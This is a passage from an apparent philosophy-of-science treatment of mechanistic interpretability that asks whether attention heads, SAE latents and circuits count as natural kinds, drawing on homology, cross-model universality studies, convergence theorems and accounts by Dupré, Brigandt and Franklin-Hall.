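Some philosophers accept homology but deny that homologous parts form natural kinds. They extend Ghiselin and Hull's view that species are individuals, and hold that all vertebrate forelimbs are parts of a single historical individual. One reason is that forelimbs have changed during evolution, while natural kinds are not supposed to change. Another is that parts of an individual have to be causally connected. Suzuki and Tanaka quote the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky's joke that the nose and tail of one dog can't be on different planets. Two pieces of gold can be, because members of a kind need no causal connection.

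Suzuki and Tanaka think that Griffiths's historical essences hide this difference. If relations to ancestors can be an essence, then a single organism is also a natural kind, defined by its relation to its parents. They similarly object to using Boyd's clusters for homology, because once history is just another property in the cluster, the line between homology and analogy becomes vague. But they are also dissatisfied with treating homologues as individuals, because that leaves little room for serial homology. They prefer to describe homologues as "persistently reproducible modules", which share features with both individuals and kinds.

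*Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* takes a more relaxed position. A group of organisms such as a species can be both an individual and a natural kind. Biologists do better to treat it as a kind when classifying and as an individual when studying how it evolves. The paper compares homologues to species as units that evolve.

Heads in networks fit this fairly well. An induction head in GPT-2 Small and its copies in every model fine-tuned from GPT-2 Small form a group that resembles an individual, because the group has a single origin and a history of changes, and no unrelated head can join it. Researchers should treat the group as an individual when they study what fine-tuning did to that head. To learn what usually happens to induction heads during fine-tuning, they have to compare many such groups, and each head then serves as an example of a kind.

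We can still make predictions about the group if we treat it as an individual. What we learn about a person on Monday helps us predict what that person will do on Tuesday, and what researchers learn about a head in a base model often helps them predict how its copies will behave. But these predictions cover only copies, so they give no reason to expect the same head in a network trained from a new seed.

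## Similar units in independently trained networks

Induction heads in networks trained from different seeds are at most analogues, because the networks share no trained ancestor. Many interpretability researchers still treat the likeness between such units as some of the best evidence that they are real. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks trained separately end up with similar units.
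2. They are very unlikely to do so by coincidence.
3. So the units reflect something beyond one network or one method.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) traces the universality hypothesis to 2020 work by Chris Olah and colleagues, which also showed that the early layers of different vision models resemble one another. Earlier evidence comes from a 2015 study, described in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), in which separately trained networks learned some features that matched individually. The networks also shared regions of activation space, but each spanned them with its own directions. Researchers later found much the same with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds.

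### A shared model of reality

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained with different objectives and on different data are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when one is trained on images and another on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and better models come closer to representing what casts them. Huh and colleagues expected convergence partly because each new task rules out some ways of representing the data, which leaves fewer ways for a model that can do many tasks.

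"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to each other than the weak ones did. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the caption in the language model, and measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with the vision models.

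In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measures. They report that many measures give a positive score to unrelated representations, and that this score rises with network size. Wider layers allow more chance agreement, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, of which researchers usually report only the best-matching pair. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and found the score τ that shuffled pairs exceeded only about 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if the raw score is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.14.

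Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this comparison sets a local measure against global ones that also depend on distances. They built a global measure that finds the shortest set of links connecting all the samples in each representation, then counts the links that both representations share, ignoring their lengths. The number of shared links also increased with model size, but requiring the distances to match as well weakened the trend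 at both the local and global scales. If they are right, networks converge on how things are related across the whole representation space, and much less on its exact geometry.

These measures compare whole layers, so they are only indirect evidence about units. Two networks could represent exactly the same photographs as similar without having any neuron, latent or attention head in common.

### Two kinds of similarity in number representations

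In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the vectors a language model looks up for these tokens before any other processing. Researchers already knew that some parts of these embeddings rise and fall with a regular period as the number increases. Parts with a period of 10, for example, have similar values for 13, 23 and 33. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves, shows this pattern as a spike at a period of 10.

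Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, several networks of other designs, and word embeddings that predate large language models. They also found the spikes in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A table of counts has no internal computation, so the spikes alone can't show that two networks share a unit.

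A stricter test is whether a simple linear classifier can identify a number's last digit from its embedding. For this test, the researchers trained networks of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens. The score below is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification, so a score of 85 means the classifier got about 87% of last digits right.

| System | Spike at period 10 | Score for reading the last digit |
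| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) | Yes | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | Yes, stronger than the transformer's | About 0 |
| Counts of each number in the text | Yes | About 0 |

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary for passing this test but not sufficient. In a simplified version of their construction, let r be a number's last digit and m the number formed by the digits before it, so that 482 has r = 2 and m = 48. Suppose the number's embedding is the single value r + 0.01m. The embeddings of all numbers that end in 2 lie between 2 and 3, so a classifier can easily separate them from the rest. If the embedding is r + m instead, then 500, 491, 482 and seven other numbers with different last digits all have the value 50, so the last digit can't be recovered. The spike is equally tall in both cases because it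 depends only on the average embedding for each last digit.

The researchers then changed the training text to find the source of each kind of similarity. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the spikes, but the classifier's score fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between passages, keeping runs of numbers intact but separating them from their surrounding words, the score fell from 85 to 29. The spikes therefore require only the overall frequencies, while the classifier's ability to read last digits depends on how numbers occur with words and with other numbers.

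Network design also matters. The LSTM learned readable digits once the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. So the convergence premise is true of the spikes in nearly every system, but of readable digits only with certain combinations of data, design and training algorithm.

### A transformer and a Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared two language models of different designs, Pythia with 160 million weights and Mamba with 130 million. Mamba processes text in order and, instead of using attention heads, updates a running summary, called its state, at every token.

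They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents each on every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they recorded its activations on a million tokens, then searched all the Mamba SAEs for the latent whose activations correlated most strongly with them. In so large a search, even random latents would produce fairly high correlations, so they ran it with a random SAE as a baseline. They also compared Pythia with a copy trained from another seed, and compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

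| What the Pythia latents were matched with | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Random SAE | Below 0.20 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia from a different seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia, with new SAEs | 0.806 |

On these figures, changing the design of the network lowered the average match by only 0.044 more than changing its seed. Much of the shortfall from a perfect match comes from the SAEs, which differ from each other even on one model. The matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a latent in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba. Neurons matched much less well, with an average of 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078, so a comparison of neurons alone would have shown little universality.

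The best-matched latents were mostly the simplest, such as those that respond to one particular word or punctuation mark. Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs also find such latents in networks with random weights, because the structure is already in the text. The random SAE doesn't control for this. A Mamba with random weights would have been a better control, since it would show how much of the agreement requires training. Latents for more complex themes had lower correlations, although Wang and colleagues point out that two such latents can respond to the same theme but be activated most by different examples.

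They also found an induction circuit in Mamba with the same two steps as a transformer's, combining neighbouring tokens and later retrieving the result. In a text of the form [A][B] … [A], however, a transformer's induction head reads from the position of B, while Mamba stores the pair one position later, at the token after B. When the researchers disturbed what entered the state at that later position, in the layer that mattered most, the model's preference for B fell sharply. Disturbing it at other positions made no substantial difference. They don't know why Mamba has this delay. Like the clock and the pizza, the two circuits match when described coarsely, here as two steps, but differ in detail, here in which position holds the information.

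*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) gives an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23. These scores don't refute Wang and colleagues' correlations, which are on a different scale, but they are a reason not to infer similar function from similar activations.

### Methods built to find sharing

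When two SAEs are trained separately, their latents can fail to match. Some newer methods instead train one dictionary on several networks together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes a single SAE trained to take in activations from any of several vision models and reconstruct those of the others. Each latent then has a direction in every model, but this doesn't show that the models share a concept. If one model has a unit for grass and another has one for the colour green, both would be active on photographs of meadows, and a joint dictionary might use a single latent for the two.

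However, the researchers measured how evenly each latent's activity was spread over the models, and found some latents that all the models shared, some that only two shared, and some that belonged to one model. Joint training therefore doesn't force every latent to be universal, though it could still produce too many universal ones.

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, extended the approach from concepts to circuits. They trained a dictionary across the layers of two large vision models at once and looked for the latents that each model needs to recognise a class, such as rabbits. Typically a few hundred latents belonged to both models' circuits, and these alone achieved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of others belonged to only one model's circuit, which the researchers attribute to the models giving different weight to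 shared concepts.

The high accuracy is limited evidence, because many different subsets of a circuit might be enough to recognise a rabbit. The other experiment, which transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the second, is more persuasive. If the shared latents were only a convenient description of both models, there would be little reason to expect them to work as parts of the second one. It would still help to know how many "shared" latents the method finds when one of the two models has random weights.

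Joint dictionaries can also miss concepts that models share. Wang and colleagues warn that crosscoders, joint dictionaries meant to show how models differ, may attribute a concept to only one model when both have it but respond most strongly to different examples. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to language models of different designs and presents the method as a first step whose results other methods must confirm.

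### The same job done differently

Two units that respond to closely matching inputs may still work differently. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* tested this by studying how transformers compare the sizes of numbers, a task they perform with reliable accuracy. In Qwen models of various sizes, a few attention heads wrote the relevant information. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Agreement within a family is weak support for universality, because the developer probably used similar data and designs throughout.

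Other comparisons are mixed. *Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by how similarly a model processes them, and found nearly the same groups in GPT-2 Small and Pythia. In both, for example, tasks on singular and plural verbs formed one group and recall of facts formed another. But the attention heads shared by many tasks were in early layers in GPT-2 and in middle to late layers in Pythia. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for tasks that combine several steps differ between families of models with about a billion weights. If this also holds for much larger models, a circuit found in one company's model would not predict the circuit in another's.

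Some researchers look for similarity at a more abstract level than components. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict a sequence that moves at random among four states. In each model, he isolated a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activation space. Removing this subspace reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while keeping only this subspace preserved its accuracy. The three subspaces were almost perpendicular to one another, but the activations within them had a correlation of about 0.99 after a suitable change of coordinates.

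The networks clearly hold the same information in different places, but the task nearly guarantees this. To predict well, a network must distinguish the four states, and a linear transformation followed by a shift can turn any four points that don't lie in one plane into any other four. So the near-perfect match may show little more than that each network distinguishes the states. Schiffman's results for large language models have less of this weakness. In each of six models from four families, he found a single direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and reversing it inverted the grammatical number in the text the model wrote. But the choice between "is" and "are" has only two values, so one direction is the least that any model could use.

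### Shared causes

The second premise, that similar units are unlikely to arise by coincidence, is hard to dispute. But the similarity could have many other explanations. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, with the same objective of predicting the next token. Any of these could explain why their units are similar, so we learn less from the similarity than we would if the networks had less in common.

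Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that shared causes of this kind explain most convergence. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an organism can perceive and finds important. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but it doesn't see red. Bosch and colleagues suggest that a neural network also has an Umwelt, which its data, design and training objective determine. The overlap between two systems' constraints then determines where they represent things similarly.

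The two hypotheses disagree about the remaining differences between networks. On the Platonic view, as Bosch and colleagues describe it, there is one best representation, and any difference between two networks is error that should shrink as they improve. Bosch and colleagues instead see many differences as adaptations. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart and one trained to find tumours represent images differently, but neither has a worse model of the world. Bosch and colleagues cite systematic differences among species, among people and among networks, including many vision networks' reliance on texture where people rely on shape.

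Much of this evidence concerns systems with different senses or narrow ranges of tasks, and Huh and colleagues had already accepted that different sensors may limit convergence. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Bosch and colleagues allow that a few representations could be universal. The two groups still disagree about whether differences among broadly trained networks would disappear with enough size and data. Bosch and colleagues doubt it, but they consider the question too hypothetical to help explain the differences we observe.

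Fu and colleagues' study of numbers offers a partial test, though it was not designed as one. They trained networks from scratch on long additions in different number bases. The networks developed readable remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. Nothing about a quantity itself makes its remainder after division by 10 special. The convergence of language models on periods of 2, 5 and 10 therefore reflects the human convention of writing numbers in base 10, which they all learn from text.

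A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could fairly answer that decimal numerals are part of the reality that generates the text. But if that reality includes our notation, convergence is less significant. It would show that a representation doesn't depend on one network, but not that it is independent of human ways of dividing things up.

### When convergence has to happen

Yamins and Nayebi ask under what conditions two networks would have to be aligned. They start from an informal principle that Yamins had proposed with the philosopher Rosa Cao, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, a relation they call contravariance. Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks relies on the same idea. Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems about two kinds of alignment.

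Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear transformation and a shift turn one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual neurons match one to one, apart from rescaling. Strong alignment seems a much stricter condition, because blending neurons destroys it but preserves weak alignment. The first theorem is that, for hard enough tasks, networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers are also strongly aligned.

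Suppose a layer of network A has two neurons with inputs x and y, and the matching layer of network B has two neurons with inputs x + y and x − y. The layers are weakly aligned because each pair of inputs is a linear combination of the other. Each neuron sets negative inputs to zero, so A's outputs bend where x = 0 or y = 0, and B's bend where x = −y or x = y. No linear transformation of A's outputs can move these bends onto B's lines, so if the next layers of A and B use these neurons, those layers won't be weakly aligned. In general, then, if the next layers use the neurons and are weakly aligned, the neurons must match.

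The argument covers only neurons whose bends affect the next layer on inputs from the task. Let d be the number of neurons in A's layer, and m the smallest number of such neurons with which any network of the same general design could do the task. Then

fraction of neurons that match ≥ m/d.

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires at least 700, then at least 70% must have a partner in the other network. If the task requires only 50, the theorem guarantees partners for only 5%. A related theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer, rather than two aligned layers. If the networks are also minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant neurons, then strong alignment spreads backwards through the earlier layers. Rare exceptions exist, but a network with randomly chosen weights would almost never be one. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of both theorems,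 since real networks are never perfectly aligned.

So convergence must occur if the task is hard, the networks are minimal, their final layers already agree, and training doesn't steer them towards the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to test whether real networks are minimal and how training behaves. They suspect that m/d is often fairly large, because language models keep predicting better as they get bigger, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful.

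Schiffman's experiments with modular addition give some reason for doubt in easier cases. One circle is enough for that task in theory, but his networks used several, and networks trained from different seeds used different ones. When he continued training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the networks kept adding circles until they had nearly all of the 26 available. This is far more than the task requires, so m/d would be small and the theorem would guarantee little. Yet two networks that each used every available circle would still use the same circles, so redundancy can also produce convergence, even when solutions are not scarce.

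In transformers, the theorems apply to neurons and attention heads but not to the individual entries in the list of numbers that the layers share. This fits the earlier point that the architecture gives neurons and heads a basis that directions in the list lack. The theorems therefore don't cover most SAE latents, including those that Wang and colleagues matched. If neurons do converge on hard tasks, the case for treating them as natural units would be stronger than their mixed responses suggest, and interpretability researchers may have abandoned them partly because people find them hard to describe.

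### Analogues as kinds

Convergence supports the three senses of "real" distinguished at the beginning to different degrees. It supports independence of method only if different methods find the same units. When researchers apply SAEs to two networks and get matching latents, both results depend on the assumptions of SAEs. Convergence doesn't support independence of an investigator's aims, since the same investigator chose what to compare in both networks. It gives only limited support to independence of human concepts because the networks share training text, as the decimal numerals show. It does establish fairly well that a unit isn't an accident of one training run, and that we can expect to find it again in networks trained under similar conditions.

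Analogous units in separately trained networks can count as kinds on some accounts. Accounts that define kinds by descent exclude them, because the networks have no common descent. Boyd's account requires only that some mechanism keep a kind's properties together, and a demand that every network faces could do this by making training favour the same combination each time. Slater's account does not require a mechanism. Bosch and colleagues note that light-sensitive cells have evolved several times. Biologists can still generalise about these cells, but only about what detecting light requires.

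Not every recurring property identifies a natural kind. A spike at period 10 recurs in nearly everything trained on text, but we can't infer from it whether the last digit is readable. Readable last digits are better evidence of other properties. Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on long additions. Both had the spikes, but the one with readable digits learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. This is only one comparison, and the two networks had also learned from different text, but a kind should have this sort of connection between its properties.

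The induction circuits of Pythia and Mamba show how far a researcher can infer from one analogue to another. Knowing how induction works in a transformer, she could correctly predict that Mamba must combine neighbouring tokens before it can use them. But she would mispredict the position where Mamba stores the result, and if she disturbed the state's input at B, she would find almost no effect. For findings that specific, she would do better to rely on a relative of the same network.

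## Dependence on the investigator's aims

The researchers who found induction circuits in both Pythia and Mamba were looking for induction, and someone with other interests might have picked out different components. Craver argued that such interests partly determine where a mechanism ends and which mechanisms count as the same. Many philosophers of kinds now accept some version of that claim, but they disagree about whether a kind that depends on our aims can still be real.

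### Dupré's many classifications

Botanists have classed onions and garlic in the lily family, but florists don't count them as lilies. John Dupré argues that the florist's grouping is as good as the botanist's, because the members of each group share objective properties and our interests determine only which similarities we attend to. His view, called promiscuous realism, doesn't rank scientific classifications above everyday ones, and it allows classifications to cut across one another.

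The best argument for this dependence comes from biology. Wilson, in *Promiscuous Realism*, a critique of Dupré, held that an integrative conception of species is a real alternative to Dupré's pluralism. Dupré (1996), in a reply with the same main title, agreed that evolutionary, ecological and morphological phenomena are connected, but saw no good reason to expect them to yield identical groups of organisms. He allowed that one might have expected the groups to match if organisms had simple structural essences, as chemical kinds are supposed to. Attention heads don't seem to have such essences either. Researchers can sort them by what they attend to, what they write or which circuits they take part in, and these sortings need not agree.

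The main objection to promiscuous realism is that it rules out very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dividing people into left-handed and right-handed. The division rests on a real property and helps scissor manufacturers, but we learn little else from it. The attention heads in even-numbered layers also share a real property. A promiscuous realist can answer that some groupings are more informative and serve more of our interests. That is a sensible reason to prefer them, but it ranks groupings by their usefulness to us, and under promiscuous realism they all still count as natural.

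### Brigandt on scientists' interests

Brigandt, in *Natural Kinds and Concepts*, makes the investigator's aims part of his account. He is interested in functional kinds, whose members do the same job but may share no structure. Money includes coins, cheques and bank records, yet economists can make generalisations about it, such as Gresham's law that people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. Ecologists likewise generalise about how predator and prey numbers change together, although predators differ greatly in anatomy.

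Philosophers have often denied that functional kinds are natural, but Brigandt thinks this debate is moot. He prefers to ask what inferences and explanations scientists want from a grouping, and how well the grouping supports them. He still calls himself a realist about kinds, because the world determines whether the inferences succeed.

One argument that kinds depend on the investigator's aims is that we can't judge a kind by counting the properties its members share, because the count ignores what scientists need the kind for. Induction heads fit this argument well. Two of them may have quite different weights, but grouping them together still supports generalisations about how they relate to other heads. For instance, each needs an earlier head to write information about the preceding token into the positions it reads.

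Brigandt can assess a grouping relative to each aim, but he has no way to compare groupings made for different aims. Suppose one team divides a network to detect deception, another divides it to improve translation, and both succeed. On his account, there is no further question about which division is more natural. He would probably accept this, since he denies that the world has a unique classification scheme. It is a drawback for anyone who hopes to learn something about the network that doesn't depend on either project.

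### Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, wants natural kinds to depend less on us. She imagines a space of possible inquirers, arranged by how similar their aims and mental capacities are. Someone who shares all our scientific aims but doesn't care about wombats is close to us, while someone who cares only about the relative speeds of animals is much further away. On her view, natural kinds match the categories that serve both actual inquirers and most of their neighbours well. She calls these categories bottlenecks because different purposes lead to them, as liquid from all parts of a bottle reaches the neck.

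She gives two reasons to expect bottlenecks. First, properties come in clusters, so inquirers who care about different properties will often end up with the same groups. Second, some categories are useful in many explanations. For example, nerve cells in snails and seals release chemical signals in response to chemical signals, and explaining almost any behaviour of a nervous system requires the category of nerve cell.

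Franklin-Hall's argument against full realism starts from the fact that scientists' priorities influence their categories. She cites Robin Hendry's suggestion that chemists might have defined the elements partly by atomic weight if the early ones had cared more about the speed of reactions. A realist who thinks that natural kinds don't depend on us, but who learns what they are from scientific categories, must explain why the two match. Predictive success doesn't explain it, because scientists with strange priorities would also succeed by their own standards. The realist seems able to explain the match only as good luck. She avoids the problem by accepting that we partly determine what it takes to be a natural kind.

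Dupré could reply that if there are many real classifications, most sensible priorities will lead to one of them without luck. So the argument works best against realists who recognise only a few privileged kinds.

Franklin-Hall's own account has a different weakness, because its results depend on how similar to us an inquirer must be to count as a neighbour. If only near-copies of us count, almost every category we use is a natural kind, but if the neighbourhood is very wide, perhaps no category is. Franklin-Hall acknowledges that we set this threshold. A category's status then depends less on what we happen to be studying, but it still depends on whom we regard as similar to us.

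### Two definitions of one task

Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a task and a measure of how well the network does it, then removing components to see which ones matter. The circuit they find therefore depends on how they defined the task.

Take the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle, and suppose that only three words could come next: "Mary", "John" and "the". The scores of the two names start at 0 and the score of "the" stays at 4. Three heads change the scores:

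- The *name-expecting* head adds 4 to both names, because a person is likely to come next.
- The *copying* head adds 2 to "Mary".
- The *suppressing* head subtracts 2 from "John", which has already occurred twice.

The final scores are 6 for "Mary", 4 for "the" and 2 for "John". One researcher defines the task as choosing the right person, so she measures the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Another defines it as predicting the right word, so he measures the probability of "Mary", which the network computes as e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴ + e²), or 0.87. Both researchers keep any attention head whose removal lowers their own measure by at least a quarter.

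| Head removed | "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0.87 |
| Name-expecting | 4 | 0.12 |
| Copying | 2 | 0.47 |
| Suppressing | 2 | 0.79 |

The first researcher reports a circuit made of the copying and suppressing heads. The second reports the copying and name-expecting heads. Neither has made a mistake. The name-expecting head raises the scores of both names equally, so it has no effect on the choice between them. The suppressing head has little effect on the probability because "the" was already more probable than "John". A lower cut-off would bring the suppressing head into the second circuit, but no cut-off above zero would bring the name-expecting head into the first.

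Only the copying head is in both circuits, so it is the better candidate for a unit that doesn't depend on how someone phrased the question. But it is a poor candidate for the circuit, because a circuit is supposed to produce the behaviour and the copying head alone doesn't. With the other two heads removed, "Mary" scores 2 and "the" scores 4, which gives "Mary" a probability of about 0.12. Taking the overlap identifies what the two tasks have in common rather than what performs either of them.

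Overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Some components are in every circuit because removing them damages everything the network does. If two heads can do the same work, two methods may each find a different one, so the circuits share no head even though they share a role.

### A bottleneck test for circuits

Franklin-Hall doesn't discuss neural networks. The following test is this reference's own adaptation of her idea, and its numbers are invented.

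Researchers would find a circuit for each combination of, for example, three definitions of the task that colleagues would accept, two measures of success and three methods of switching components off, which makes 18 circuits. They would then count how many of the 18 contain each attention head and, for comparison, how many of 18 circuits for unrelated tasks contain it. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so if each circuit were 20 heads chosen at random, a head would appear in two or three of the 18 on average.

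| Head | Circuits for the name task (of 18) | Circuits for unrelated tasks (of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 17 | 3 |
| Suppressing | 9 | 2 |
| A head in the first layer | 18 | 17 |

The copying head is the bottleneck. The first-layer head survives every variation, but it does so for any task, so its survival is not evidence about names. The suppressing head resembles what Franklin-Hall calls a neutral kind, which serves either actual inquirers or some of their neighbours but not both. Researchers who study the choice between names have good reason to keep it.

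Counting heads one at a time can't show which of them belong together. For that, researchers could take each pair of heads c and d and compute

together(c, d) = (circuits that contain both) / (circuits that contain at least one).

Two heads that appear in the same eight circuits score 1. Two heads that appear in 12 circuits each but share only six score 6/18, or about 0.33. The first pair is a better candidate for a single unit, although each of its heads appears in fewer circuits. This part of the test addresses whether heads are parts of one unit more directly than the overlap does, since a group of heads can be a unit without appearing in every circuit. It would still miss pairs that substitute for each other, because those would rarely appear together.

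The test has the same problem as the neighbourhood, since somebody has to choose the 18 combinations. Methods may also agree only because they share an assumption, such as that removing one head at a time reveals its importance. Researchers could reduce the first problem by reporting which groups of heads they still find as they widen the range, for example from rewordings of one sentence to other sentences about people, and then to any task that involves copying a word. A group that they still find after widening the range several times has a stronger claim to be a natural kind than one that they lose the first time. People still have to choose the order in which to widen the range, and Franklin-Hall doubts that any ranking of how objective things are could itself be objective.

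### Natural latents

A theorem about agents with different theories gives a sharper version of the idea that some categories serve many inquirers. *Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, concerns two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, or latents. (These are hidden variables in general, not the latents of an SAE.) The theorem tells us when one agent can be sure that a variable of hers corresponds to something in the other's theory. In the simplest case there are two observations, X₁ and X₂, and the variable L must meet two conditions:

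- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows L, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** anyone can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose somebody tosses a bent coin 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first thousand results, X₂ the second thousand, and L the coin's probability of landing heads. Once we know L, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. We can also estimate L closely from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so L very nearly meets both conditions. With only two tosses, L would still mediate between them, but we couldn't estimate it closely from just one.

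The conditions are sufficient when they hold exactly. Let M be any variable in the other agent's theory that mediates between X₁ and X₂. By redundancy, L = f(X₁) and L = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. But both equal L, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so M determines L. If M is also redundant, the same argument shows that L determines M, so the two agents' variables are equivalent. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions do, and that no weaker conditions would guarantee it.

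To apply this to a network, we could let X₁ and X₂ be the outputs of two copying heads and L be the name the model is about to write. If we can tell the name from either head's output alone, and the two outputs are otherwise unrelated, then any accurate theory of these heads that explains why they agree must contain the name in some form. This conclusion is stronger than the one we can draw from survival in 17 of 18 circuits.

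The result in *Natural Latents* covers less, however, because its agents already agree on every prediction about the same observations, while Franklin-Hall's neighbours have different aims. Someone still has to choose the observations, and the agents still have to find out which parts of the world have variables that meet the conditions. A variable can also meet them because of the text that the network reads. If two heads both respond to French, "the text is French" may meet the conditions even in a network with random weights. Information that only one head carries will fail the redundancy condition, however much the network relies on it.

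### The objection that networks are artefacts

Khalidi's point that human products can be as real as anything else partly answers a possible objection, that people made the networks and artefacts can't have natural kinds as parts. But a thing can depend on people in different ways, and some of these matter more than others.

Franklin-Hall separates things that people cause to exist from things that people's minds partly constitute. Some particles exist only because physicists made them in colliders, while a mental state is part of a mind. She notes that a realist can allow natural kinds in both cases, as long as the facts about which groups are natural kinds don't depend on us. An attention head is more like the particle, because it would go on computing the same outputs from the same inputs if everyone forgot about it, whereas a forgotten bank note would stop being money.

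People also can't choose all the properties of the things they make. In 2019 a team led by the chemist Steven Benner announced synthetic DNA with eight letters instead of the usual four. Earlier attempts had used water-repelling molecules as the extra letters, but without the hydrogen bonds that hold a pair together, these tended to slip and distort the double helix. The chemists could decide which molecules to try, but not which ones would form stable pairs. Engineers who train a network are in a similar position. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, describes networks as grown, not built, and compares the features inside them to subatomic particles, which scientists had to posit before they could find them.

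The objection has more force against units that engineers designed. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer because OpenAI chose that number. With six, training might have divided the same work differently. Anyone who examines GPT-2 Small will find 12 heads per layer whatever they want to know, so the boundaries between heads depend on the designer rather than the investigator. Findings about single heads may therefore not extend to networks of other designs.

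"Artefact" can also mean a false result that a method produces. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed this sense in 2020 when writing about adversarial examples, such as the panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. Some research suggested that classifiers fooled in this way were responding to patterns that people can't see but that help to predict what an image shows. Buckner asked whether such patterns are proper objects of scientific study or only artefacts of how deep networks process data. Researchers face the same question about what their own tools detect. For example, an ambulance's siren seems to drop in pitch as it passes. The siren itself doesn't change, but someone who understands the cause of the drop can use it to work out the ambulance's speed. Likewise, an SAE latent that comes from the SAE's own training isn't a unit of the network, though it may be good evidence about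 something else, such as the structure of the text.

### Units that only have to be useful

Williams and colleagues suggest giving up the search for what they call the One True Decomposition. In the life sciences, a neuron's firing is a simple activity in one explanation and a mechanism made of ion channels in another, and neither level is the real one. They propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts. A stricter pragmatist would require only prediction and control, not understanding.

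The pragmatic view has a lot in its favour. When a larger SAE splits one latent into several, researchers tend to treat the split as an anomaly and ask which version is correct. If there is no single correct version, they can use whichever is better for the job. The pragmatic view also agrees with how people use explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a network always presupposes a level of precision and a way of measuring it, and that someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

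On one view, a network that generalises contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's steps, so being useful or matching the outputs is not enough. On this view, the researcher's aims affect how much of the explanation is needed but not what it is. However, many incompatible explanations of a small XOR network all passed the usual tests, which is a reason to doubt that there is always exactly one.

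If the strict pragmatist is right, researchers cannot say that a useful unit is the wrong one. For example, the SAEs with frozen random parts were as good as ordinary ones for editing what a model knows, so someone who cares only about that kind of control has no reason to prefer the fully trained ones. A pragmatist can fairly reply that the two would differ on some further prediction, and that this difference would then count. But that reply requires researchers to look for predictions that nobody currently needs, which is most of what a realist would ask of them.

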